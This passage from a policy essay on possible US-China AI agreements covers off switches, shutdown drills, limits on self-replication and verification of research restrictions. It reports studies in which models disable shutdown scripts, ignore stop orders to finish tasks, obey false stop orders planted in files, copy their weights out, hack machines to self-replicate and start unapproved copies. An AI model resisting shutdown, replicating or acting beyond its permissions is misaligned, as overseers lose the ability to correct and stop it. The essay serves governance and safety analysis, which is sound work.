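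Compliance would be harder to observe than under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A ship's crew can see a vessel coming too close, but at least two of the organisations Claude entered had not noticed. A government might also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident once the victim discovered it. The clause would at least oblige that government to stop the attack, and the victim could ask for the agent's records and check whether they matched the government's account.

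Reports like these would need engineers at both ends. Yang describes the present channel as little more than an open line between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xiao suggests the governments start by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which they could do before agreeing on any clause.

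## Switching systems off: the model or the data centre

A government that hears of a break-in like those of 2026 will want the developer to stop the system at once. The Chinese and US governments have both expressed support for an off switch. China's UN ambassador called for a stop button in 2023, and Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, cites the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

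A state can promise that its model will not resist an order to stop, or that its infrastructure will let the operator stop every copy even if the model resists.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

An agent pursuing a goal has a reason to keep running, because it can seldom reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This holds even if the agent does not fear death or value its own existence.

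In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third requirement makes the problem hard, since a simple device such as a pocket calculator meets the first two.

Thornley's first theorem gives the agent three choices: leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Let g be the chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and f the smaller chance if the agent interferes. If the agent values staying on at U and shutting down at P, its choices are worth:

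leave the button alone: g × P + (1 − g) × U

prevent the pressing: f × P + (1 − f) × U

Suppose U is 10, P is 4, g is 50 per cent and f is 10 per cent. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 and interfering is worth 9.4, so the agent interferes. An agent that valued shutting down more would try to get the button pressed. The proof relies on six conditions rather than on numerical values. Most of them, such as preferring a better chance of a better outcome, are hard to drop from a useful agent. The condition that the agent has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself is more open to dispute.

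The second theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely be indifferent to whether it stays on, which would avoid the problem. For example, an agent that discovers facts and always prefers more of them may have a short run or a long one, and may find between zero and five facts in either. There are then 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. So it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to interfere.

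The third theorem is about patience. An agent that cares about later results will sometimes accept worse results now to control the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Developers want patient agents because long tasks require them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something may be going wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want would take it into account. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained a strong and general enough dislike of tampering into an agent. Thorstad's objection is a good reason not to assume that agents will resist, but a rival needs positive evidence that they will stop and, given the theorems, cannot take this for granted.

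Researchers including Thornley have trained simple agents in grid games to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad points out that this lowers performance whenever a longer run would achieve more. In one example, an ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collect both coins, while the neutral agent extends it only some of the time. If commercial or military agents also performed worse after this training, each government would be more eager for the other's agents to have it than for its own to.

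### What models do when told to stop

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, tested 13 leading models. It asked each model to solve maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, Palisade warned the model that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by disabling the script. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

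Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the instruction added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2 per cent when the model was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

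Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought ambiguity explained the original result, because the models had been told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which took priority. In the team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the shutdown command in 84 per cent of runs after a simple warning, and in all 1,000 runs when the instructions gave shutdown priority. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task, so the team found little sign of a survival drive.

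Palisade replied that it had never claimed there was one, and agreed that the models resisted mainly to finish their work. The two groups still disagreed about how well clearly worded instructions prevent resistance. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports Palisade's finding that clear wording lowers resistance but "often does not eliminate it". The motive matters less to a rival state than the result, since an agent that disables its off switch to finish a task is still running. But if obedience depends on a sentence in the instructions, inspectors have to check both the model and its instructions, which a developer can rewrite in minutes.

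Newer models do better, at least on a simpler test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), inserted an order to stop into records of agents at work. They ran 63,000 trials across seven models, using 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six kinds of order and ten points in the work. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether the order was genuine. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 1.4 per cent on real developers' sessions and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

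Biyani and colleagues also tried orders without a signature, and false orders hidden in files that the agents read. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Did not obey a signed order | Did not obey an unsigned order | Obeyed a false order in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
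| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last column matters a great deal between rivals because an enemy can plant a file to switch off an agent that obeys stop orders from any file. Signatures reduce this problem by letting an agent obey only its operator, but they do not remove it. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some agents tried to finish their task before stopping. When one order to stop cited a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

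These rates can't be compared with Palisade's to measure progress, because Palisade's models could sabotage the shutdown, while the models here could only decline it. An agent that talked its operator out of ever giving the order would get a perfect score under Biyani and colleagues' method. Their use of real sessions does help with the problem of models recognising tests. When AI judges were asked how likely each transcript was to be a test, they gave the altered sessions an average of 0.79 and genuine use 0.81.

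Even a 0.3 per cent failure rate is awkward for an agreement. An operator with 10,000 running agents would expect 30 to carry on after the order, and would then need another way to stop them.

### What a full shutdown requires

The other way is to stop the machines. Axios notes that advanced systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Operators have to take several steps:

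1. Someone with authority gives the order, in a form that staff and machines can recognise as genuine.
2. Staff stop the running jobs. Data-centre software often restarts a job that has failed, so they must disable automatic restarts first.
3. They cut the network connections and then the power, including the batteries and generators that keep servers going when the grid fails.
4. They account for every copy, including backups, test versions and copies on rented or customers' machines.

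If staff suspect that the system is resisting, they should cut the outgoing connections before stopping the jobs, because an agent can send harmful commands in a fraction of a second. They also have to account for anything the agent has started. *Human Control* (2023) gives a mathematical definition of shutdown that requires any subagents to stop too.

Accounting for every copy of a model may be the slowest part of shutting it down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took six days to find a running version that its shutdown had missed. A shutdown does not have to erase stored backups, because they cannot act, and neither government would agree to destroy weights that were expensive to train. But staff have to know where each backup is and who could start it.

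Someone must also order the shutdown. OpenAI has been rebuilding its response system since the Hugging Face attack, and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor reading agents' reasoning. Autonomous shutdown would be faster than waiting for a person, but the monitor might be unreliable. Fortune (2026) describes University of California experiments in which models tried to protect other models from shutdown. A developer could back up the monitor with a simple rule that needs no AI, such as cutting the connection when outgoing traffic passes a set limit.

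### Three legal meanings of "stop"

The most detailed legal definition of shutdown is in California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all its derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown "promptly" and a written account of when they would do so. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for their customers' models.

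The words "controlled by a developer" exclude stolen copies and downloaded open-weight models. This makes the duty feasible, but a developer could comply fully while copies of its model ran elsewhere. The bill set no time limit for a shutdown. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which gives an operator a defensible reason to hesitate.

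The European Union's AI Act has a narrower rule, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to bring it to a safe halt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". An employer who presses the button stops only its own system, and the same model keeps running for everyone else.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are mainly about content. A provider that finds illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. A suspended chatbot may still run inside the company for research.

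An American developer and a Chinese one could therefore each say truthfully that it had stopped a model and mean different things. An agreement would need its own wording, for example:

> Each party shall ensure that its developers can stop every running copy of a covered model at listed sites within ten minutes of an order from a named official, and keep it stopped until that official lifts the order.

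This is precise about time, place and authority. Each government would keep its own switch and choose its own official.

### When a copy is already loose

The clause would not help against a copy that had left the listed sites. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) studied three measures that one state could in principle take quickly by itself against a dangerous system that had spread around the world: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue system.

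Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports Vermeer's conclusion that none of these options is reliable and that all could do catastrophic damage. A nuclear explosion in space could bring nuclear retaliation, since other states might take it for the start of a war. The internet would be hard to shut down because it was built to route around failures. For example, well over a thousand machines in many countries answer at the 13 addresses used by the servers at the top of its naming system. Shutting all of it down would also wreck the economy that the measure was meant to save. AI sent to delete copies of a rogue AI from other people's computers would look much like a cyberattack to their owners. In *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vox quotes Vermeer's complaint that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

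RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed above all to work out where the attack came from, because other countries' responses would depend on it. A government can hardly ask Beijing to switch off a system until it knows that the system is Chinese. Because responding late is so damaging, the United States and China each gain if the other can stop its own systems early. This is the best argument that they share an interest in that ability.

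### Keys in a rival's hands

Some researchers would go further and let states stop each other's systems. Finke describes proposals in which the members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt development by withholding its key. A chip might need a new licence every month, signed by the key holders, and stop working without one. Members could then stop the chips of a member that broke the agreement without having to persuade it to stop.

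The number of keys determines who has this power. If there are n keys and a data centre needs r of them to run, then the number of holders who must refuse in order to stop it is:

n − r + 1

Suppose Washington and Beijing each hold one key to a Chinese data centre. If the data centre needs both keys to run, Washington can shut it down alone. If it needs only one, Beijing can keep it running and Washington's key has no effect. Giving Washington a say without a veto requires more keys. If there were five, each with a different holder, and any three could keep the data centre running, Washington would need two other holders to join it in refusing. Beijing would then worry about which countries held the other keys and how much pressure they could resist.

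A state that can shut off a rival's chips can use that power as a weapon. As hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, it could cripple them in a crisis, and each side would be tempted to act before the other did. Hackers who stole the keys that control the chips could do the same. If the chips ran on monthly licences, the victim would have up to a month to prepare before they stopped working. That would make a surprise attack harder, but the licences would be too slow to stop a runaway agent within minutes.

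Hidden switches are another worry. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if one bloc designed the processors that check another's chips, it might leave a flaw in the licensing system and later use it to restrict those chips. They suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the two disagree. This protects against a secret flaw in either processor, but a bloc could still stop the device if it could make its own processor give a wrong answer.

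In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, which the company made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contained no kill switches. Since China already objects to the possibility of a hidden American switch, it is unlikely to install one knowingly. A government would much more readily let a rival watch a shutdown than let it order one.

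### A ten-minute drill

Suppose a Chinese developer has listed four data centres, and American observers are waiting at each. The named Chinese official sends the shutdown order on an unannounced day within an agreed month. Every declared copy of the model must stop within ten minutes and stay off for two hours. American developers hold the same drill before Chinese observers.

The observers need a measurement that does not reveal the model, and electricity use is a good candidate. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. Suppose the reading falls to 0.3 megawatts, and the operator attributes the remaining power to lights and pumps. That is enough power to run about 300 chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a one-terabyte model, and 300 could run 23 copies. The observers should therefore ask for the servers to have a separate power circuit and check that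 its power draw falls to zero.

Four such drills a year would take eight hours, or about 0.09 per cent of the developer's running time. Stopping one site at a time would be less disruptive, but the developer could shift its work to the other three, and nobody would learn whether it could stop everything at once. Hospitals and other essential users would need a substitute arranged in advance, as they would in a real emergency.

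A successful drill would show that the order reached the right people, that the switches worked, and that nothing at the four sites restarted by itself. It would not matter whether the model recognised the drill, as it would in a test of the model's behaviour, because the model cannot run on servers without power. But the drill would not show that the developer would notice a problem in time for a ten-minute shutdown to help. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

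Nor would the drill reveal copies anywhere else. Let q be the observers' estimate, before the drill, of the chance that the developer has a hidden copy. Let a be the chance that the developer passes if it has one, and b the chance that it passes if it has none. After a pass, the estimate should be:

a × q / [a × q + b × (1 − q)]

A hidden copy does not make the declared ones any harder to stop, so a successful shutdown is equally likely whether or not a hidden copy exists. If the observers thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden copy before the shutdown, they should still think so afterwards, however quickly the servers stopped.

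Observers could improve on this slightly by sending questions to the developer's public chatbot during the drill. An answer from the supposedly stopped model would mean a copy was still running. This might reveal a forgotten customer-facing server, but not a copy in a secret laboratory or one that an agent had made for itself.

Switching off data centres stops a model only if the model isn't running anywhere else. A successful drill shows that the operator can shut down the listed sites, but inspectors also need good evidence that the list is complete before they can conclude that the operator can stop the model.

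## Copying and improving itself without permission

A developer's list of where its model runs becomes incomplete as soon as the model starts an unlisted copy. The Beijing red line of March 2024 is meant to prevent this by ruling out any system that could copy itself, or make itself more capable, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The full text, from IDAIS, covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". It does not say who must approve, how specific the approval must be, or how long it lasts.

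### What would count as approval

If any human can give approval, the rule prevents very little, because a criminal who releases an agent with orders to spread has explicitly approved every copy. The approver must therefore be someone with authority over the machines, such as a named employee of the company that operates them.

Approval can also be too general to settle which copies an agent may make. "Copy yourself once to this server before noon" sets the number, place and time, but "Do whatever it takes to keep the website running" might cover a thousand copies that the speaker never imagined. If a manager gave that second order in March, it is also unclear whether it still covers a copy the agent makes in October.

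The words "and assistance" cause the opposite problem because, read literally, they would forbid copying that people already allow. Data-centre software automatically starts extra copies of a popular chatbot when demand rises, and some companies let AI agents run such software. Coding agents also split large jobs among helpers that run on the same model. A person has approved all this in a general way but does not assist with each copy.

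The red line also bans an ability, since it says that no system "should be able" to copy itself. A model that could copy itself but never had would already break the rule. A clause about actions would be easier to keep and to check:

> No AI system may start another copy of a covered model unless a named employee of the operator has approved the number of copies, the machines they will run on and an end date.

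Under this clause, a company could approve up to 5,000 copies in two data centres until Friday, which leaves room for ordinary business.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test at Fudan University in Shanghai. Researchers gave two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, control of a computer and told each to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model.

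The title is stronger than the experiment supports. A person gave the order, the files were already on the machine, and the copy ran there too. The models mostly had to find files, start programs and deal with error messages, which is routine work for a coding agent. With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent.

The Fudan team answered some of these objections the next year. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems. Each had to log in to obtain a second, separate computing environment, move its files there, install missing software and start a working copy. The researchers had deliberately left some of the necessary software off the list they supplied. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded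 seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which succeeded three times, was small enough to run on a good personal computer.

OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models could manage only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities, and published their own agent software so that others could check. But people still gave the order and supplied the login details, so the trials provide little evidence about whether an agent could find and take over a computer by itself.

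The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench covers more of the process, but in separate tasks. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four areas, which are obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these groups. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up a copy and keeping access to its machine.

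A model can succeed at each step separately and still fail to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how well such studies measure what they are meant to. They counted the second Fudan study as weak evidence that models could replicate and the original RepliBench results as weak evidence that they could not, and called the overall case "speculative". They also pointed out that the most realistic test of a dangerous ability may be one that no responsible researcher would run. They assessed only models available up to mid-2025.

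Newer models do much better. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had agents do the whole job in one run, including breaking into the second machine. The researchers, at Palisade Research, counted a success when the new copy answered questions. They left out runs in which the model refused, which makes some models look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use:

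| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

Only the open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction.

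The targets were easy, since each had one planted weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Each also had the expensive chips needed to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts worked, one copy would become about 18 in ten hours, but only if the copies kept finding machines like these. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

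Anthropic has tested whether a model could run on cheaper machines. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), it bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes. In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the global call for red lines.

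Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests. It also reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled, and that the model on the TV boxes was in that range. The simulated devices had a maintenance connection that required no password. Anthropic calls the results an upper bound and writes, as quoted by Saxton, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

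Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports Anthropic's warning that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading across household devices. Anthropic said such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). An operator can cut the power to a data centre but has no such control over devices in people's homes.

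### Whether models copy themselves unasked

All these tests measured whether models could copy themselves or spread when a person told them to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to measure whether models tend to copy themselves without being told. They put 21 models in charge of a simulated online service and did not mention copying. In one setting, rising demand slowed the service, and the model could fix this by starting more copies of itself.

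More than half the models showed a marked tendency to start too many copies of themselves. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both fixed the problem in all ten of their trials, so a test of ability alone would have given them the same score. But Qwen made more copies than it needed every time, 66 in all, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded what the task required.

Making too many copies is different from making them without permission. In a variation, the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the task of restoring the service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in two trials, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4, which had looked careful before, still made copies in all ten. It may have taken the order to restore the service as permission. An inspector would have to determine whether any agent with conflicting instructions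 had done the same.

This experiment involved a company's own service on its own machines, so it is weak evidence that a model would try to escape. Air and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some evidence of this under artificial conditions. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had copied itself out during its break-ins of 2026.

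For now, trouble seems more likely to come from a person ordering a model to copy itself than from a model doing so without being told to. A rule against unapproved copying will cover such orders only if it specifies whose approval counts.

An agreement could not simply adopt the companies' own rules on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate, but the 2026 version no longer lists replication among the abilities that trigger them. OpenAI has moved replication to a research category that does not delay releases. Both companies made these changes as models were getting better at replicating themselves.

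### How much AI research AI already does

Copying has a fairly clear meaning, but "improving itself" could describe much of what AI companies now do every day. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. As recently as August 2025, most of the Anthropic staff who answered a company survey said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

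In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) wrote in June that human engineers and researchers remained important in AI research, but expected the balance between people and AI to shift substantially within several years. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Code is the easiest part to count and may not be the most important. An agent that writes 90 per cent of the lines for an experiment that a person designed has contributed less than one that chose the experiment. The companies' safety frameworks therefore look at the effect on research:

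- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a "High" threshold for a model that helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated research. One sign of it would be a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Versions of Anthropic's policy from before 2026 asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A higher threshold concerned a dramatic acceleration in progress.
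- Google DeepMind's framework of 2025 has a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

These thresholds measure how much AI contributes, whether or not anyone approved the work. A company that reaches one usually has to add security or safeguards and can then carry on. OpenAI's top level, however, calls for a halt until the company has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

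A simple ban on AI improving AI would prohibit much more than unauthorized self-improvement. Developers use models to write training software, produce practice problems, filter data and grade the answers of other models. They train small models on the output of large ones. Ordinary search programs, some much older than chatbots, try hundreds of training settings and keep the best. The ban would also hinder safety work, since Anthropic uses Claude to audit new models and search its records for misconduct. No leading developer in either country could obey such a ban without going back to methods it gave up years ago.

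### Where to draw the line

Negotiators could instead base the rule on authorisation, as the Beijing scientists did. Developers would give up little, since they could keep their methods as long as an accountable person had approved the work. Both governments have reason to want such a rule, because neither gains when the other's systems start research that nobody ordered. But it would not slow anyone down, since a government could approve a project to build superintelligence and still comply fully.

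A limit on computing power could forbid AI systems from running training above a certain size, even if someone had approved it. The threshold would be clear, but much useful research falls below any practical limit. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or with about 10²¹ operations in total.

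Eight H100s cost around $250,000 at 2025 prices and would perform 10²¹ operations in under four days, a tenth of the amount at which even the draft superintelligence agreement would require approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

The finding has limits, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need bigger clusters to learn which are worth keeping. A compute limit would therefore miss many discoveries but could still catch a developer using them.

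A third possibility is to limit how fast capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A limit on how fast AI capabilities may advance removes the need to decide whether a person or a machine made a discovery, because only the result counts. But a developer learns how capable a model is only after training it, so a breach would become apparent only once the model already existed. The developer could also keep its best model secret and show inspectors a less capable one.

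A limit on how fast models may improve would also preserve the leading state's advantage. Suppose American models score 150 on an agreed index, Chinese models score 140, and neither may gain more than 10 points a year. If both improve by the maximum, China will stay 10 points behind while the agreement lasts. Chinese critics who already see safety talk as a way to hold their country back could fairly cite the limit as an example.

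The last approach is to ban research on particular subjects, as the draft superintelligence agreement would. Negotiators might forbid work on new training methods while allowing work on medical uses or on safety. Scher does not say which subjects they should choose, and the choice would be difficult. Learning from human feedback, for example, made models both more obedient and more useful, so it would have fit both the allowed and the forbidden categories. Reviewers would also have to predict what research will lead to, which experts often get wrong.

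### Five cases under two clauses

Two draft clauses show how much depends on the choice. The first draws the line by authorisation:

> Clause A: No AI system shall train or alter a model unless a named person has approved the work in advance, including its purpose, computing budget and end date.

The second draws it by computing power:

> Clause B: No AI system shall plan and carry out training that uses more than 10²² operations, whoever has approved it.

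Consider five things an agent might do at an AI company:

1. A researcher approves a search for better training settings. The agent tries 200 of them on a small model, using 10¹⁹ operations each.
2. The agent designs a large training run of 10²⁵ operations. Three senior researchers study the plan for a week and approve it, and the agent carries it out.
3. The search in the first case finishes early. The agent spends some of the leftover budget, 10²⁰ operations, testing an idea of its own.
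4. A manager approves a year-long programme "to improve training efficiency". Agents run 10,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each, and nobody looks at most of them.
5. The agent finds idle chips overnight and trains a successor to itself with 10²⁴ operations. Nobody knows until morning.

| Case | Clause A (authorisation) | Clause B (compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved search, 2 × 10²¹ operations in all | Allowed | Allowed |
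| 2. Approved large run, 10²⁵ | Allowed | Breach |
| 3. Agent's own small experiment, 10²⁰ | Breach | Allowed |
| 4. Year-long programme, 10²⁵ in all | Unclear | Unclear |
| 5. Unapproved large run, 10²⁴ | Breach | Breach |

The clauses give the same result for the harmless search and for the alarming overnight run. They give different results for the second case because it was large but well supervised, and for the third because it was small but nobody had asked for it. An official worried about a rival's sudden advance would care more about the second case. One worried about loss of control would care more about the third, since an agent that reuses a budget for its own purposes may do so again with a larger one.

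The fourth case is probably the closest to how laboratories will work, and neither clause settles it. Under Clause A, the answer depends on whether a year of research is one "piece of work", and under Clause B, on whether inspectors count each experiment separately or add them up. American and Chinese lawyers could each find a reading that suited their own companies.

Negotiators could improve both clauses by requiring stricter approval for larger work. One approval might cover a batch of small experiments for up to 30 days, with a limit on their combined computing power. Any run above 10²³ operations would need its own approval. The second case would then be allowed, the third would be a breach, and the manager in the fourth would have to renew the approval every month and say what the agents were doing.

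### When approval is only a signature

A person can approve work without understanding it. The coding tools that Air and colleagues used normally ask permission before running a command, but users can turn these requests off with a setting known as YOLO ("you only live once") mode. Someone who answers the same question 200 times a day has good reason to turn the requests off, and even a user who leaves them on may click "yes" without reading them.

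Expertise does not solve this, since OpenAI's own responders saw no need to stop a suspicious hacking test in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. As AI research becomes harder to follow, approvers will also depend more on summaries that AI systems write, perhaps of proposals those systems made. An approver whose employer is racing a competitor will also feel pressure to say yes.

An agreement could at least make careless approval easier to detect. Airport security systems sometimes add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices. Inspectors could similarly slip in, say, 20 research requests a month that plainly break the rules, for example by asking for access to the approval system itself. An approver who usually catches 80 per cent of such requests has only about a 1 per cent chance of catching all 20, so a perfect score would be good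 evidence that the approver is paying attention. Inspectors from a rival state could write the test requests without seeing any of the real ones.

Planted requests would catch inattention but not poor judgement, because they would have to be clearly wrong. It would also help if approvers could refuse without harming their careers, and if they, as well as the company, were held responsible when a project they approved went badly.

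### Checking restrictions on research

A rival would also want to know about research that never reached an approver. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, sorted by where inspectors would use them. Scher assumes an agreement that bans research towards superintelligence outright, which is much stronger than the Beijing red line.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
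| Watching declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, signed statements from employees |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
| Stopping the spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Limits on building or releasing models that can do AI research |

Five of the 28 measures only discourage cheating, as Scher says. They include public warnings from national leaders, training for researchers, and all three measures in the last group.

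Many of the others have precedents. An American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none ever has.

For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI reviewer could read all of a laboratory's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, which would keep the company's methods from foreign inspectors. The two governments would have to trust the reviewer and be sure that it had seen all the code and that nobody, including the AI systems under review, could trick it.

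Inspectors could also look for undeclared methods in training runs on large clusters, which would be under observation. A secret team might invent a better training method on eight hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of it. This check would not help if the team also had a large hidden cluster, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

AI researchers are another source of evidence while people are still needed to do the research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced work, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Most would probably obey a clear law. Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

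A rule against unapproved improvement would need much less inspection. A government could approve its own secret research programme, so the programme would not break the rule and inspectors would have no reason to search for it. They could check training runs on declared chips against a register of approvals and ask about any run that had none. They could also compare the number of copies running with the number approved. These checks would mainly reveal careless developers and disobedient agents, which each government has its own reasons to find. They would not reassure an official who mainly fears that the other side will deliberately build superintelligence first.

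## Weapons help: a model that cannot or a model that will not

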